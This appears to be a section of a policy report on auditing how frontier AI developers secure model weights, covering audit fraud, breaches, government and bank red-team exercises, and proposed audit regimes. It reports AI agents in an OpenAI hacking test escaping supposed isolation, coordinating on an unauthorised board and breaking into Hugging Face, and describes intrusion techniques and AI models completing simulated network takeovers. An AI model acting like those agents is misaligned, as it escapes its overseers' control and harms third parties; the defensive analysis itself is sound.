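In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied faking anything. It said that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that customers may choose their own auditor, and that its templates are only starting points. It also said that reports based on the same standard controls naturally share wording. This reasonably explains identical descriptions of controls, but not the identical test results that the accuser also alleges.

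Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers and wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and halting any automation involved in the auditors' work. But he maintained that the accusations mixed fabrications with material taken out of context, and that someone had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal its data. Such a theft would explain how the documents became public, but it would not show whether the reports were sound.

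The accusations remain unproven. Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, but its departure does not establish what the auditors did. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests that such practices are probably unusual, but says there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

A customer who reads a single SOC 2 report would struggle to spot this kind of problem, because one set of clean results looks normal. The pattern appears only across hundreds of reports, and confidentiality agreements usually prevent anyone from comparing that many. A regulator with the power to collect reports could compare them. Frontier developers can afford better than a $6,000 audit for themselves, but they may accept a report from such an audit when a small supplier's staff have access to the developers' systems.

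### Three incidents at AI companies

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

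Public accounts leave unclear which audits OpenAI had undergone by then and whether any covered the forum. A SOC 2 audit of a product sold to customers could easily exclude a discussion forum for researchers. The public learned of the intrusion only from the press, more than a year later, so a list of OpenAI's incidents published in 2023 would not have included it. The intrusion did not require a state attacker, and it is hard for outsiders to check the company's opinion that the hacker was not one.

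In the second incident, the gap was more likely at a supplier. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations because the model was good at finding software flaws. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access had spread to its own.

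The users could query the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. The incident matters for weight security because it suggests that people without a state's resources got around the limits on one of the most closely restricted models of the time. If the audit left out suppliers, an assessor could have tested every account at Anthropic and missed these users. Once suppliers were in scope, checking their accounts and removing those that no longer need access would be an ordinary audit task.

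The third incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills in environments it believed were isolated. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

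Hugging Face advertises a SOC 2 Type 2 report, but the agents still got in. It is not clear whether the auditors had tested the systems that the agents entered. The isolation failure at OpenAI is more relevant to weights. An assessor relying on documents and interviews would presumably have concluded that the agents were isolated. To discover the failure, the assessor would have needed to start inside the environment and try to get out. The public reports do not describe any theft of OpenAI's weights. But the SL5 draft depends on isolation to keep weights in, and OpenAI, a leading developer, took more than a week to notice that its isolation had failed.

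### What breaches leave out

Investigators write about attacks that succeeded, so apart from the firewalls in the SolarWinds case, the record contains almost nothing about attacks that a control stopped. A list of breached companies with certificates therefore cannot show that certificates are useless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies hold a certificate, and in one year 15 certified and five uncertified companies suffer a breach. Three quarters of the breached companies are certified, but the yearly risk is 1.7 percent for certified companies (15 ÷ 900) and 5 percent for the others (5 ÷ 100).

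Hindsight also makes failures look easier to catch. Investigators of the Microsoft breach knew which key to look at, but an assessor beforehand would have had hundreds of controls to check and might have considered the age of one consumer key a minor point. The Board partly answered this objection by asking other cloud companies what they did, but it relied on their own descriptions of their defences.

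The cases also include only intrusions that somebody noticed. British victims of Storm-0558 lacked the detailed logs that the State Department had bought, which made it hard for the UK's cyber security agency to check Microsoft's claims about earlier activity. Few breaches get an investigation as thorough as the Board's. The US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another Chinese campaign, this one against American telephone companies.

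Developers could record the attempts that their controls block, such as refused requests to open a weight file. Those records would help show whether the controls stop ordinary intruders, but they would contain few attempts by the best intelligence agencies, whose operators try to avoid triggering any controls.

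## Attack tests on organisations that met their standards

An organisation can also run an attack test to find out how it would fare against skilled intruders. People with permission to break in try to reach an agreed target, and usually only a few of the defenders know about the test.

An auditor would check the 500 access grants in the earlier example by picking 25 and reviewing the approval behind each one. An attack tester would try some of the routes an attacker could take to the weights. The tester needs only one account that can open the weight files, and will ignore the grants altogether if someone has left a readable backup on another server. Testers also choose each step based on the result of the last, so they can discover that three small weaknesses together allow a theft, whereas an assessor who marks each control separately would record only the individual weaknesses.

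The drawback of an attack test is that it covers less than an audit. Readers learn about the routes the team tried and very little about the others, whereas an audit shows how each control in the sample performed.

### Five months inside a federal agency

US federal agencies must follow controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue behind FedRAMP, so testing one shows how well an organisation bound by such a list withstands attack. The law lets the cybersecurity agency CISA test civilian agencies with or without warning. In early 2023, CISA began an exercise of about eight months at a large, unnamed agency. For five months its team imitated a foreign state's hackers, and only a few trusted contacts there knew about the exercise. For the other three, the team worked openly with the agency's defenders to improve their detection.

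The team got in through a public web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unfixed for three months. On a server behind it, the team found old backup files that any user could read, took a scrambled password from one of them and cracked it with a common word list. The account had administrator rights on much of that part of the network. The team reached the rest through the agency's own security scanner, which regularly logged in to each machine to look for weaknesses. A careless detail in how the scanner ran commands let the team capture its password.

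The team could not go further at first because it had no passwords for the separate Windows network. It sent phishing emails to employees who often dealt with the public, and got in when one of them opened an attachment or link. On a shared drive, it found a file left by a former employee that listed the passwords of several powerful accounts. Two of the passwords were more than eight years old. The team eventually controlled the whole Windows network, including servers that the agency ranked among its most valuable. None of those servers had noticeable extra protection.

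CISA told the agency's security team about the intrusion after five months, when the team did not appear to be investigating it. System administrators had noticed odd network behaviour caused by the intrusion and spent weeks looking into it without telling the security team. Protective software had caught several of the intruders' tools, including the first phishing payload, but staff did not always read its alerts daily. The agency would still have satisfied an auditor who asked only whether it had such software.

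| Weakness the team used | Could an assessor working from a control list have found it? |
|---|---|
| A web server without a three-month-old fix | Yes, by scanning for missing updates |
| Passwords more than eight years old | Yes, from a list of accounts and the dates their passwords changed |
| Alerts that nobody read | Yes, by comparing alerts with the staff's responses |
| A readable backup file containing a password | Only by searching that particular server |
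| A scanner that exposed its own password | Only by studying how the scanner ran its commands |
| Trusted connections to other agencies | Rarely |

Half of these are failures of ordinary controls, so the test is stronger evidence that the agency maintained its controls poorly than that the list of controls is inadequate. The last row shows a gap in how audits are done. The team used the agency's connections to a partner organisation to crack the password of an account there. That account had too few rights to get the team onto the partner's machines, but it led to a powerful account at a second partner. The team cracked that password too and used it to reach one of the second partner's machines from the agency's network. According to CISA, regular assessments and audits rarely test such routes because other organisations own the networks, and legal agreements or secretive suppliers get in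 the way. A frontier developer that rents its computers from a cloud company and gives contractors accounts has similar connections.

A fault in one of the team's tools sent 8 gigabytes out of the network in a single afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not treat the traffic as abnormal. A system that misses a sudden 8-gigabyte flow may well miss a larger one, but the episode doesn't prove that a thief could remove a frontier model unnoticed, because 10 terabytes of weights would take 1,250 afternoons at that pace. The agency also kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so investigators could not have reconstructed a theft from a year earlier.

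CISA's team set out to imitate a state attacker but relied on publicly known techniques. CISA reports that an unknown third party also exploited the flaw in the web server software. The tested agency was therefore probably vulnerable to a competent criminal gang, and the test never reached the point where a state's special abilities would have mattered.

### Two tests that organisations requested

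CISA has also tested organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as energy or water supplies, at their request. In 2022 it attacked a large organisation with several sites, which CISA (2023) described as having a "mature cyber posture". The team got lasting access to the network and moved from site to site. The defenders noticed none of this, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

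CISA reported that the team reached machines next to the organisation's sensitive business systems. Login prompts that required a second factor kept it out of one system, which is direct evidence that a listed control stopped a skilled team. It had a workable plan for getting into another but ran out of time. That result does not show whether the system's defences would have held, because a real intruder would have kept going.

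In the other case, which CISA published in November 2024, the team compromised a domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to the network, and a control panel for physical equipment (CISA (2024)). The test lasted three months, according to GBHackers' *CISA Details Red Team Assessment Including TTPs & Network Defense* (2024). As WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) explains, the team got in through a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely, that an outside firm had left behind after an earlier security assessment. The federal agency's scanner had also revealed its password to the intruders. Security checks need powerful access, and at both organisations the intruders used that access in their attack. A regulator who sends assessors into a developer's weight storage should require them to remove their tools and accounts afterwards.

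The organisations are anonymous, so outsiders cannot look up which audits they had passed. They are also unlikely to be typical. An organisation that asks the government to test its defences is probably more careful than most, which makes the results more worrying. However, CISA chooses which tests to publish, and a test in which the defenders won would offer fewer lessons.

### The Pentagon's yearly findings

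The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has sponsored attacks on military networks during exercises for more than two decades and reports to Congress every year. It ran 45 assessments in fiscal 2021, according to its *Cyber Assessment Program*. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that it supported more than 70 in fiscal 2025. These included 16 assessments during exercises, 12 cooperative events, six long-running campaigns and nine missions that tested the physical security of military sites. The nine missions found weaknesses at several sites that would have let someone who got inside reach the networks.

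DOT&E also observed that its testers, whom it calls red teams, are finding it harder to gain and keep access. It had reported the same for fiscal 2018. Edwards (2019), in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*, quotes its estimate that the improvements were "not outpacing" the growing abilities of potential adversaries.

Better defences could explain this result, but so could weaker testers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, covering fiscal 2019, described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and nation-state attackers. Three years later, DOT&E wrote that shortages of people and resources still limited its ability to imitate such attackers, and it again asked for better-resourced teams in its latest report. The findings therefore support the claim that Pentagon networks have become harder for these testers to enter, but it is much less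 certain how the networks would fare against Chinese or Russian intelligence.

Commanders also limit the tests. In fiscal 2025 they were cautious about simulated attacks that might disrupt the training their exercises were meant to provide, and allowed controlled effects with a low impact. Yet in fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple attacks using radio signals caused critical disruptions to missions. The detailed results are classified. DOT&E gives them to the owners of the networks, who can act on them, and gives the public a summary. Results of attack tests on AI developers would probably be shared in the same way, since a published list of working routes to the weights would help thieves.

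### Banks that regulators attack on purpose

Financial regulators have made attack tests a routine part of supervision. The Bank of England and two other British regulators run a scheme called CBEST, which was ten years old in 2024 (Bank of England, *2024 CBEST Thematic*). A bank, insurer or other important firm enters the scheme because regulators put it on their list, because it volunteers, or because it has suffered an incident (Bank of England, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*).

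Each test has four phases. First, the firm and the regulator agree on the scope. A specialist company then develops scenarios for who would plausibly attack the firm and how. A second company uses those scenarios to attack the firm's live systems. Finally, the firm plans its repairs and the regulator follows up. A small control group inside the firm manages the test. CREST, the body that accredits the testers, says that in tests of this kind the institution stays in control and can order a temporary halt if it fears damage.

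The 13 tests in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) most often imitated state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Testers found unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords kept in spreadsheets, and help desks that did little to check who was calling. Some firms had not separated their software development systems from those that serve customers. The same fault at an AI developer would let an attacker who broke into a research machine reach the customer-facing service, or the reverse.

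The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics in the 13 tests, or about 36 per test. The summary gives no count of failed attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated, and it doesn't report how many teams reached their final target. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* concluded that basic gaps persist even in the world's most regulated institutions, and the published weaknesses support that conclusion. The same firms rated their own use of intelligence about attackers, and their scores beat the targets in every area. Those scores measure something narrower than overall security, but they are one more reason to discount self-assessment.

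A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* objected that CBESTs are "limited point in time assessments" and argued for continuous automated checks alongside them. The objection is fair and applies equally to most audits. The two methods also complement each other, since a script can check every access grant each hour and a tester can find a server the script doesn't cover.

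The European Union made similar tests compulsory through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. National authorities select the most important institutions, which must undergo a threat-led test on live systems at least every three years. Many of the methods come from an earlier European framework, TIBER-EU. Under TIBER-EU, the parties agree in advance on "flags" for testers to try to capture, and 10 to 12 weeks is considered a reasonable length for the attack. Afterwards the authority issues an attestation that the institution carried out the test properly. A bank can therefore receive the attestation even if the testers captured every flag, as long as it followed the procedure and planned its repairs.

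### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the physical security of each nuclear power plant with a mock attack at least once every three years. In exercises held over several days, a trained force tries to get past the guards into the plant and reach equipment whose loss could release radiation. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers that register hits.

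Unlike a bank regulator, the commission fixes the strength of the attackers beforehand. Its "design basis threat" describes the numbers, weapons and skills of the attackers that every plant must be able to defeat, though the details are secret. A plant that stops the mock force has therefore shown fairly precisely what kind of attack it can withstand. Tests of weight security could do the same using RAND's security levels, because each level is tied to a class of attacker.

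Under the commission's rules, however, plant owners need not protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", including foreign governments, which are the military's job. No such division of labour exists for model weights. A private company's network is the first and often the only barrier between them and a foreign agency.

The exercises also had to become realistic. In 2003 the GAO reported that plants had used more guards during exercises than on a normal day, that some mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and that they carried rubber guns. Defenders still know when an exercise is coming, because real guards have to protect the plant during it and could shoot the mock attackers by mistake. A team testing computer systems can work unannounced, as CISA's did for five months.

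### How FedRAMP's penetration test compares

Under FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines, an accredited assessor runs a penetration test before a cloud service is first approved and every year after that. FedRAMP prescribes the starting points, which include the open internet, one customer's account (to see whether the tester can reach another's), and a phishing email to the provider's staff. The Moderate and High baselines also call for a separate red-team exercise, which gives testers more freedom.

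| Scheme | Who attacks | Do the defenders know? | How often | Attacker imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's test of a federal agency | CISA's staff | Only a few trusted contacts | When CISA decides | A foreign state |
| CBEST | Accredited firms that the bank hires | Only a small control group | When regulators ask or the firm volunteers | States, criminal groups, insiders |
| DORA | Testers who meet the law's conditions | Only a small control team | At least every three years | Whoever is likely to attack that institution |
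| Nuclear mock assaults | A trained mock force | Yes | At least every three years | The threat that the regulator defines |
| FedRAMP penetration test | An accredited assessor | Usually | Yearly | Nobody in particular; the starting points are fixed |

FedRAMP's test is the easiest to repeat and compare, and it can show that a customer cannot break out of one account into another. It is a poor measure of whether defenders would notice an intruder, because security staff usually know about the test. Its scope is also narrower. A FedRAMP tester who found a path from the approved service to a developer's research cluster would normally have to stop at the edge of the service, whereas the federal agency's intruders got into two separate parts of its network and then into another organisation.

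### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack test is hard to dispute. If a commercial team can reach a dummy weight file in 12 weeks, a state could too. A failed test is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a route if one existed.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a criminal gang could find a way to a developer's weights, and also an 80 percent chance that there is some route that only a state could use. A good commercial team might find the first kind of route 70 percent of the time and the second kind 5 percent of the time. If the team comes back with nothing, the regulator should revise both estimates:

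- For criminals, (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 0.55, so the chance that a route exists falls from 80 to 55 percent.
- For states, (0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) ≈ 0.79, so the chance barely moves.

The percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to think the second detection rate is low. Commercial testers work for weeks, while the strongest attackers RAND describes may spend years. Testers rarely use zero-days, which are expensive and lose their value once a defender has seen them. The law forbids testers to bribe an engineer, threaten a family or tamper with chips at a supplier who has not agreed to take part. They can partly make up for these limits by asking the company for an employee's account and seeing how far a dishonest employee could get. That tests the damage an insider could do, but not how easily a foreign agency could recruit one.

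Defenders also adapt to the testers they face regularly. Those at the federal agency were used to catching their in-house red team, and CISA's different tools evaded nearly all their detection rules. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testing companies between CBESTs, and says that regulators will want an explanation from firms that don't.

RAND has proposed government penetration tests of AI developers. Government testers could draw on what their colleagues know about foreign agencies' methods, but they too would need a safe way to attack machines that hold highly valuable model weights.

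### When AI does the attacking

Skilled people's time is the main cost of an attack test, and of most attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, has measured how far AI can replace that labour. It built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that a human expert would need 14 to 20 hours.

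In March 2026 the institute reported that, with the same computing budget, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Giving a model ten times the budget improved its results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person running it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version finished them in six of ten. It also completed, in three of ten attempts, a seven-step attack on simulated industrial controls that no earlier model had finished.

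An attacker who succeeds 30 percent of the time and can keep trying has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). But the simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert someone who then closes the route. The results are good evidence that AI can carry out a long intrusion on a weakly defended network, but they give little indication of whether it could do the same to a developer whose staff read their alerts.

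An auditor's judgement about which attackers a developer can withstand can become outdated even if the developer's controls stay the same. RAND classed attackers by their people and money, but a lone professional with $10,000 and a capable AI model may now be able to attempt what used to take a team. A developer that an assessor rated secure against such a person in 2024 might not be secure against one today.

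AI helps testers as well. CISA's team still had a plan to pursue when its time ran out in 2022, and software that tries dozens of routes at once would make that less common. Models that find new software flaws cheaply also weaken the old argument against using zero-days in tests, because a tester can use a new flaw, report it to the software's maker and look for another. Tests still cannot cover bribery or tampered chips. AI testers also need firm limits, particularly near the weights, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a hacking test.

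## Proposals for auditing weight security

Several groups have proposed ways to combine attack tests with lists of controls when auditing frontier developers. The tests reveal routes of attack that the lists miss, and checking the lists catches ordinary failures that a small team of testers may never come across. The groups disagree about who should run the checks, how much of the company an assessor should see, and whether to check listed controls or the developer's defence as a whole.

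### RAND's four models

In a 2025 RAND paper, Mitch and colleagues outlined four approaches. The most demanding, called SAFE-AI, would need an act of Congress to turn the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into a regulator with its own inspectors. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to follow a fixed list of controls at about SL3 and also meet outcome standards at SL3 and SL4, such as stopping sophisticated state attackers from accessing, copying or altering the weights. The regulator would review each developer's security plan, inspect its sites and have the National Security Agency (NSA) or CISA attack its systems. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours and report metrics every quarter, such as how long they took to detect intrusions. Developers below the threshold would follow only the fixed list, with yearly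 audits for those above 10²³ operations and self-certification for the rest.

The sample fines start at $100,000 for faults such as late incident reports. For systemic failures they start at $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the developer fixes the problem. But Mitch and colleagues would also cap total fines at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2 percent. A developer with $500 million of revenue would reach its $10 million cap with the opening fine, so it would never pay the daily penalties. A developer with $20 billion would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. The regulator's power to halt training or deployment would probably worry either company more than the fines.

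SecureAI, the FedRAMP extension, would need no new law. The White House budget office would require it for AI that federal agencies use, and accredited private assessors would check each developer. Approval might last two years. The required security would depend on the government data a model handles: SL1 to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data, and SL5 for secret intelligence.

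Under the third model, leading developers would set up a consortium called the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO), with non-voting government observers. Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its audits and rulings. FASSO would publish a list of certified AI models and could withdraw a certificate. Under the last model, the government would help write standards, share intelligence, test defences and screen staff, but there would be no compliance regime and each developer would decide what to adopt.

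| Model | Who must take part | Who checks | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | All developers, with heavier duties for larger models | Government inspectors and attack testers | High | High | High |
| FedRAMP extension (SecureAI) | Developers that serve federal agencies | Accredited private assessors, with FedRAMP deciding | Medium | Medium | Medium |
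| Industry certification (FASSO) | Members of the consortium | Private auditors, with the consortium deciding | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Cooperation without a regime | Nobody | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements that Mitch and colleagues based on interviews and other industries' experience, and they are not entirely consistent. In their summary, they give FASSO the best rating for limiting the burden on industry, but in a later comparison they describe that burden as moderate.

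### How the models fare against the evidence

The record on self-assessment supports SAFE-AI's use of inspectors. Outside checks found missing safeguards at defence contractors and health-care providers that had vouched for their own security. The high rating for security is harder to defend, because it depends on outcome standards that nobody can yet meet. Anthropic has said that no frontier developer can currently protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or from states with new chains of zero-days. A regulator that enforced the sample standard literally would have to fail every developer in the top tier. It would more likely approve plans to improve, and developers would then be held to whatever plans it considered good enough.

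SAFE-AI could also put a valuable model in the wrong tier, because its tiers depend on training compute, which is easy to define but only a proxy for ability. A developer that found a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and drop to a tier with lighter requirements.

SecureAI has a more basic flaw for protecting weights, because its levels depend on the customer's data. A thief who copies a model gets the same abilities whether the agency used it to sort job applications or to analyse intelligence. Nobody could qualify for its top level today, either. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

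SecureAI would still improve on the present arrangement in one respect, because it is meant to cover developers' own development systems. Mitch and colleagues note that developers can now sell to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to those systems. Developers that didn't comply with SecureAI would risk losing federal contracts. In May 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Trump administration to use the same threat, CNA reported, though its proposed review would cover models' hacking and weapons abilities and not the security of their weights. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers could decline the contracts. Agencies that depend on a developer's products could also press for its approval under SecureAI, and such pressure got Microsoft's GCC High approved.

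The closest precedent for FASSO is the payment-card industry, whose approved scanners certified a fake shop with serious flaws. FASSO's committees would include developers, and one committee would accredit the auditors, so an auditor that failed a powerful member might reasonably fear losing its accreditation. FASSO's advantage is that the developers' own engineers know which safeguards work on a training cluster.

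A regulator cannot use cooperation alone to verify that a developer has complied with the law, but cooperation could supply standards that the other three models need. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance, including SP 800-53. They found no detailed standard for several of the measures, including limits on output, monitoring of how people and programs use the weights, high-quality decoys, and regular attempts by assessors to steal the weights. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 may since have filled some of these gaps.

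### How much an auditor gets to see

RAND's models specify who would do the auditing, but an inspector who reads documents for two weeks learns much less than one who can examine any system for years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference. The levels apply to all of a developer's safety and security claims, including those about protecting weights.

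| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could detect | What could still escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of the model through an API, written statements, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
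| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside key systems, sample logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; basic security failures; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
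| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, hardware samples to take apart, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Tricks that the designers of the checks never imagined | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considers the upper two levels infeasible for now, but suggests they might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer at the Illinois law's $500 million threshold.

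An assurance level measures confidence in a finding, not the strength of a defence. An AAL-3 auditor could be highly confident that a developer's weights are badly protected. A regulator would therefore need both a security level and an assurance level, as in "SL3, checked at AAL-2". The press reports that place OpenAI and Anthropic near SL3 give only the security level.

The recommended minimum, AAL-1, provides almost no assurance that weights are secure. Querying a model through an API reveals nothing about the storage system behind it, and an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a company may run a well-built public service while leaving its weight storage exposed. AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor could find basic security failures.

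The higher levels are also better at catching a dishonest developer than at ruling out a skilled intruder. An AAL-3 auditor could discover that managers had hidden a copy of the weights, but could not rule out unknown flaws in software that the whole industry uses, which a state with a stock of zero-days would look for. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI, so wider auditing could bring them business. But their proposal includes a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

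### The case for a fixed list

A regulator can defend a fixed list of controls in court, because it can name the missing control and the developer knew about the requirement in advance. Customers can use the list to compare developers line by line. Mitch and colleagues add that a common list makes it easier for a company to spend on security, because it can trust that its competitors have to spend too.

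The first step under the first control in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditing model providers is to confirm that the company has policies specifically for checking its models and tracks their versions. An auditor could do this in an hour. Many of the failures in real breaches and attack tests were almost as easy to check for, such as a signing key years past its retirement date or a password more than eight years old.

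The best objection is that a developer may focus on meeting the listed requirements and lose sight of preventing theft. It can have a version-controlled policy that is useless. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they finish. A rule can also be wrong for a particular site. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals, where controlling who enters the building may do more good than fencing an open campus.

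Lists also go out of date, because standards bodies take years to revise a document while the abilities of attackers and their AI tools can change within months. NIST has tried to speed up the process by publishing very early "zero drafts" of AI standards, but Mitch and colleagues warn that a quick draft may lock in a method before anyone knows which is best.

These objections are weaker for criminals than for states. Criminal gangs mostly use known weaknesses, so a list that the regulator updates every year would still close most of their easiest routes in. A state agency that can pay for new methods is much less likely to need a weakness already on the list.

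### The case for reviewing the whole defence

In an outcome-based review, the developer makes a written argument that a certain kind of attacker could not steal the weights, with evidence for each step. A reviewer then tries to refute the argument. Engineers in safety-critical industries call such an argument a safety case.

Suppose a developer claims that a criminal gang inside its network could not copy a 2-terabyte model before the security team cut it off. The developer argues that its network lets out at most 10 megabytes per second, that an alarm sounds when data leaves at that rate, and that staff respond within 24 hours. In that time a thief could take:

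10 megabytes × 86,400 seconds = 864,000 megabytes, or about 0.86 terabytes

The thief would have 43 percent of the file. An assessor using a checklist might confirm that the limit, the alarm and the written response procedure were in place, and pass all three. A reviewer who attacks the argument would ask how staff had handled past alarms, and might find that an alarm raised on a Friday evening went unanswered until Monday evening. In those 72 hours, a thief could take 2.59 terabytes, more than the whole model. The reviewer would also ask whether the thief could shrink the file, send it slowly enough to avoid the alarm, or get it out by another route.

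This method tests how the controls work together, since an attacker faces them in combination. It also lets a developer use a better safeguard that is not yet on any list of controls.

Its weakness is that the result depends on the reviewer. The developer knows its systems far better than the reviewer does and may leave an attack route out of its argument, by mistake or on purpose. Two competent reviewers could disagree, which would make a penalty hard to justify. A developer that chooses its own reviewer can also look for a lenient one, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "opinion shopping". Mitch and colleagues found that flexible standards are harder to oversee at scale, though this matters less with so few developers.

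A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying the attacks developers must address rather than the safeguards they must use. Every developer would have to explain how it blocks each of RAND's 38 attack routes, so the reviewer could easily see if it had skipped one. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

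Existing schemes often combine listed controls with outcome standards. The payment-card standard lets a company replace a listed control if it can prove that the alternative achieves the same objective, and the EU's Code of Practice has a similar rule. SAFE-AI would use a list for the basics and outcome standards for state attackers. The drawback is that this applies the more subjective check to the threat that private reviewers know least about.

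### Who pays the auditor

In most current schemes the developer picks and pays its assessor, and the experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests how badly this can distort results. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that no audit firm depend heavily on one client. Other fields set the threshold for concern at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. An audit firm whose only clients were five frontier developers would earn an average of 20 percent of its fees from each, so it would need substantial other work to stay under either limit. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

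The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using assessors that developers do not pay. They would come from federally funded research centres, such as the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose agreements with the government restrict outside work. The assessors would evaluate whether models are so good at hacking that Executive Order 14409 should apply to them, and cleared officials would make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. The proposal concerns hacking ability rather than weight security, but audits of weight security would also need the secure buildings and security staff that these centres already have.

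These centres rely on government money, so one funded by the Pentagon might hesitate to fail a developer if the Pentagon had come to depend on its model. The Federation of American Scientists also objects to the executive order because it lets the head of the NSA both set the standard and judge which models meet it. SAFE-AI has a similar problem, since one institute would write the requirements, inspect the developers and impose the fines. A five-member board would oversee the institute's major decisions, but the plan does not give the board technical staff to catch mistakes.

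### Who has the skill and the clearance

Few people can judge the security of a training cluster, and many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could still do a narrow technical job under an independent lead. Security testers are easier to find because other industries already employ them. Lead auditors are harder to find because they must understand both ordinary security and AI, and see when a weakness in one exposes the other.

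Even fewer assessors are qualified to judge SL4 and SL5, because much of what governments know about foreign agencies' techniques is classified. Nevo wants the US government to speed up security clearances for key people in the AI industry so that it can share this information with them. It could do the same for assessors. But an American clearance would not help the EU's AI Office, which would need its own source of classified knowledge to judge a developer's defences against states.

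### Keeping the report away from thieves

Auditing weight security can itself create a danger, because the assessor learns how the weights are defended. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied a related danger, the access that private evaluators need to test closed models. With support from Google, they consulted 39 experts and identified seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from its answers, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work ends.

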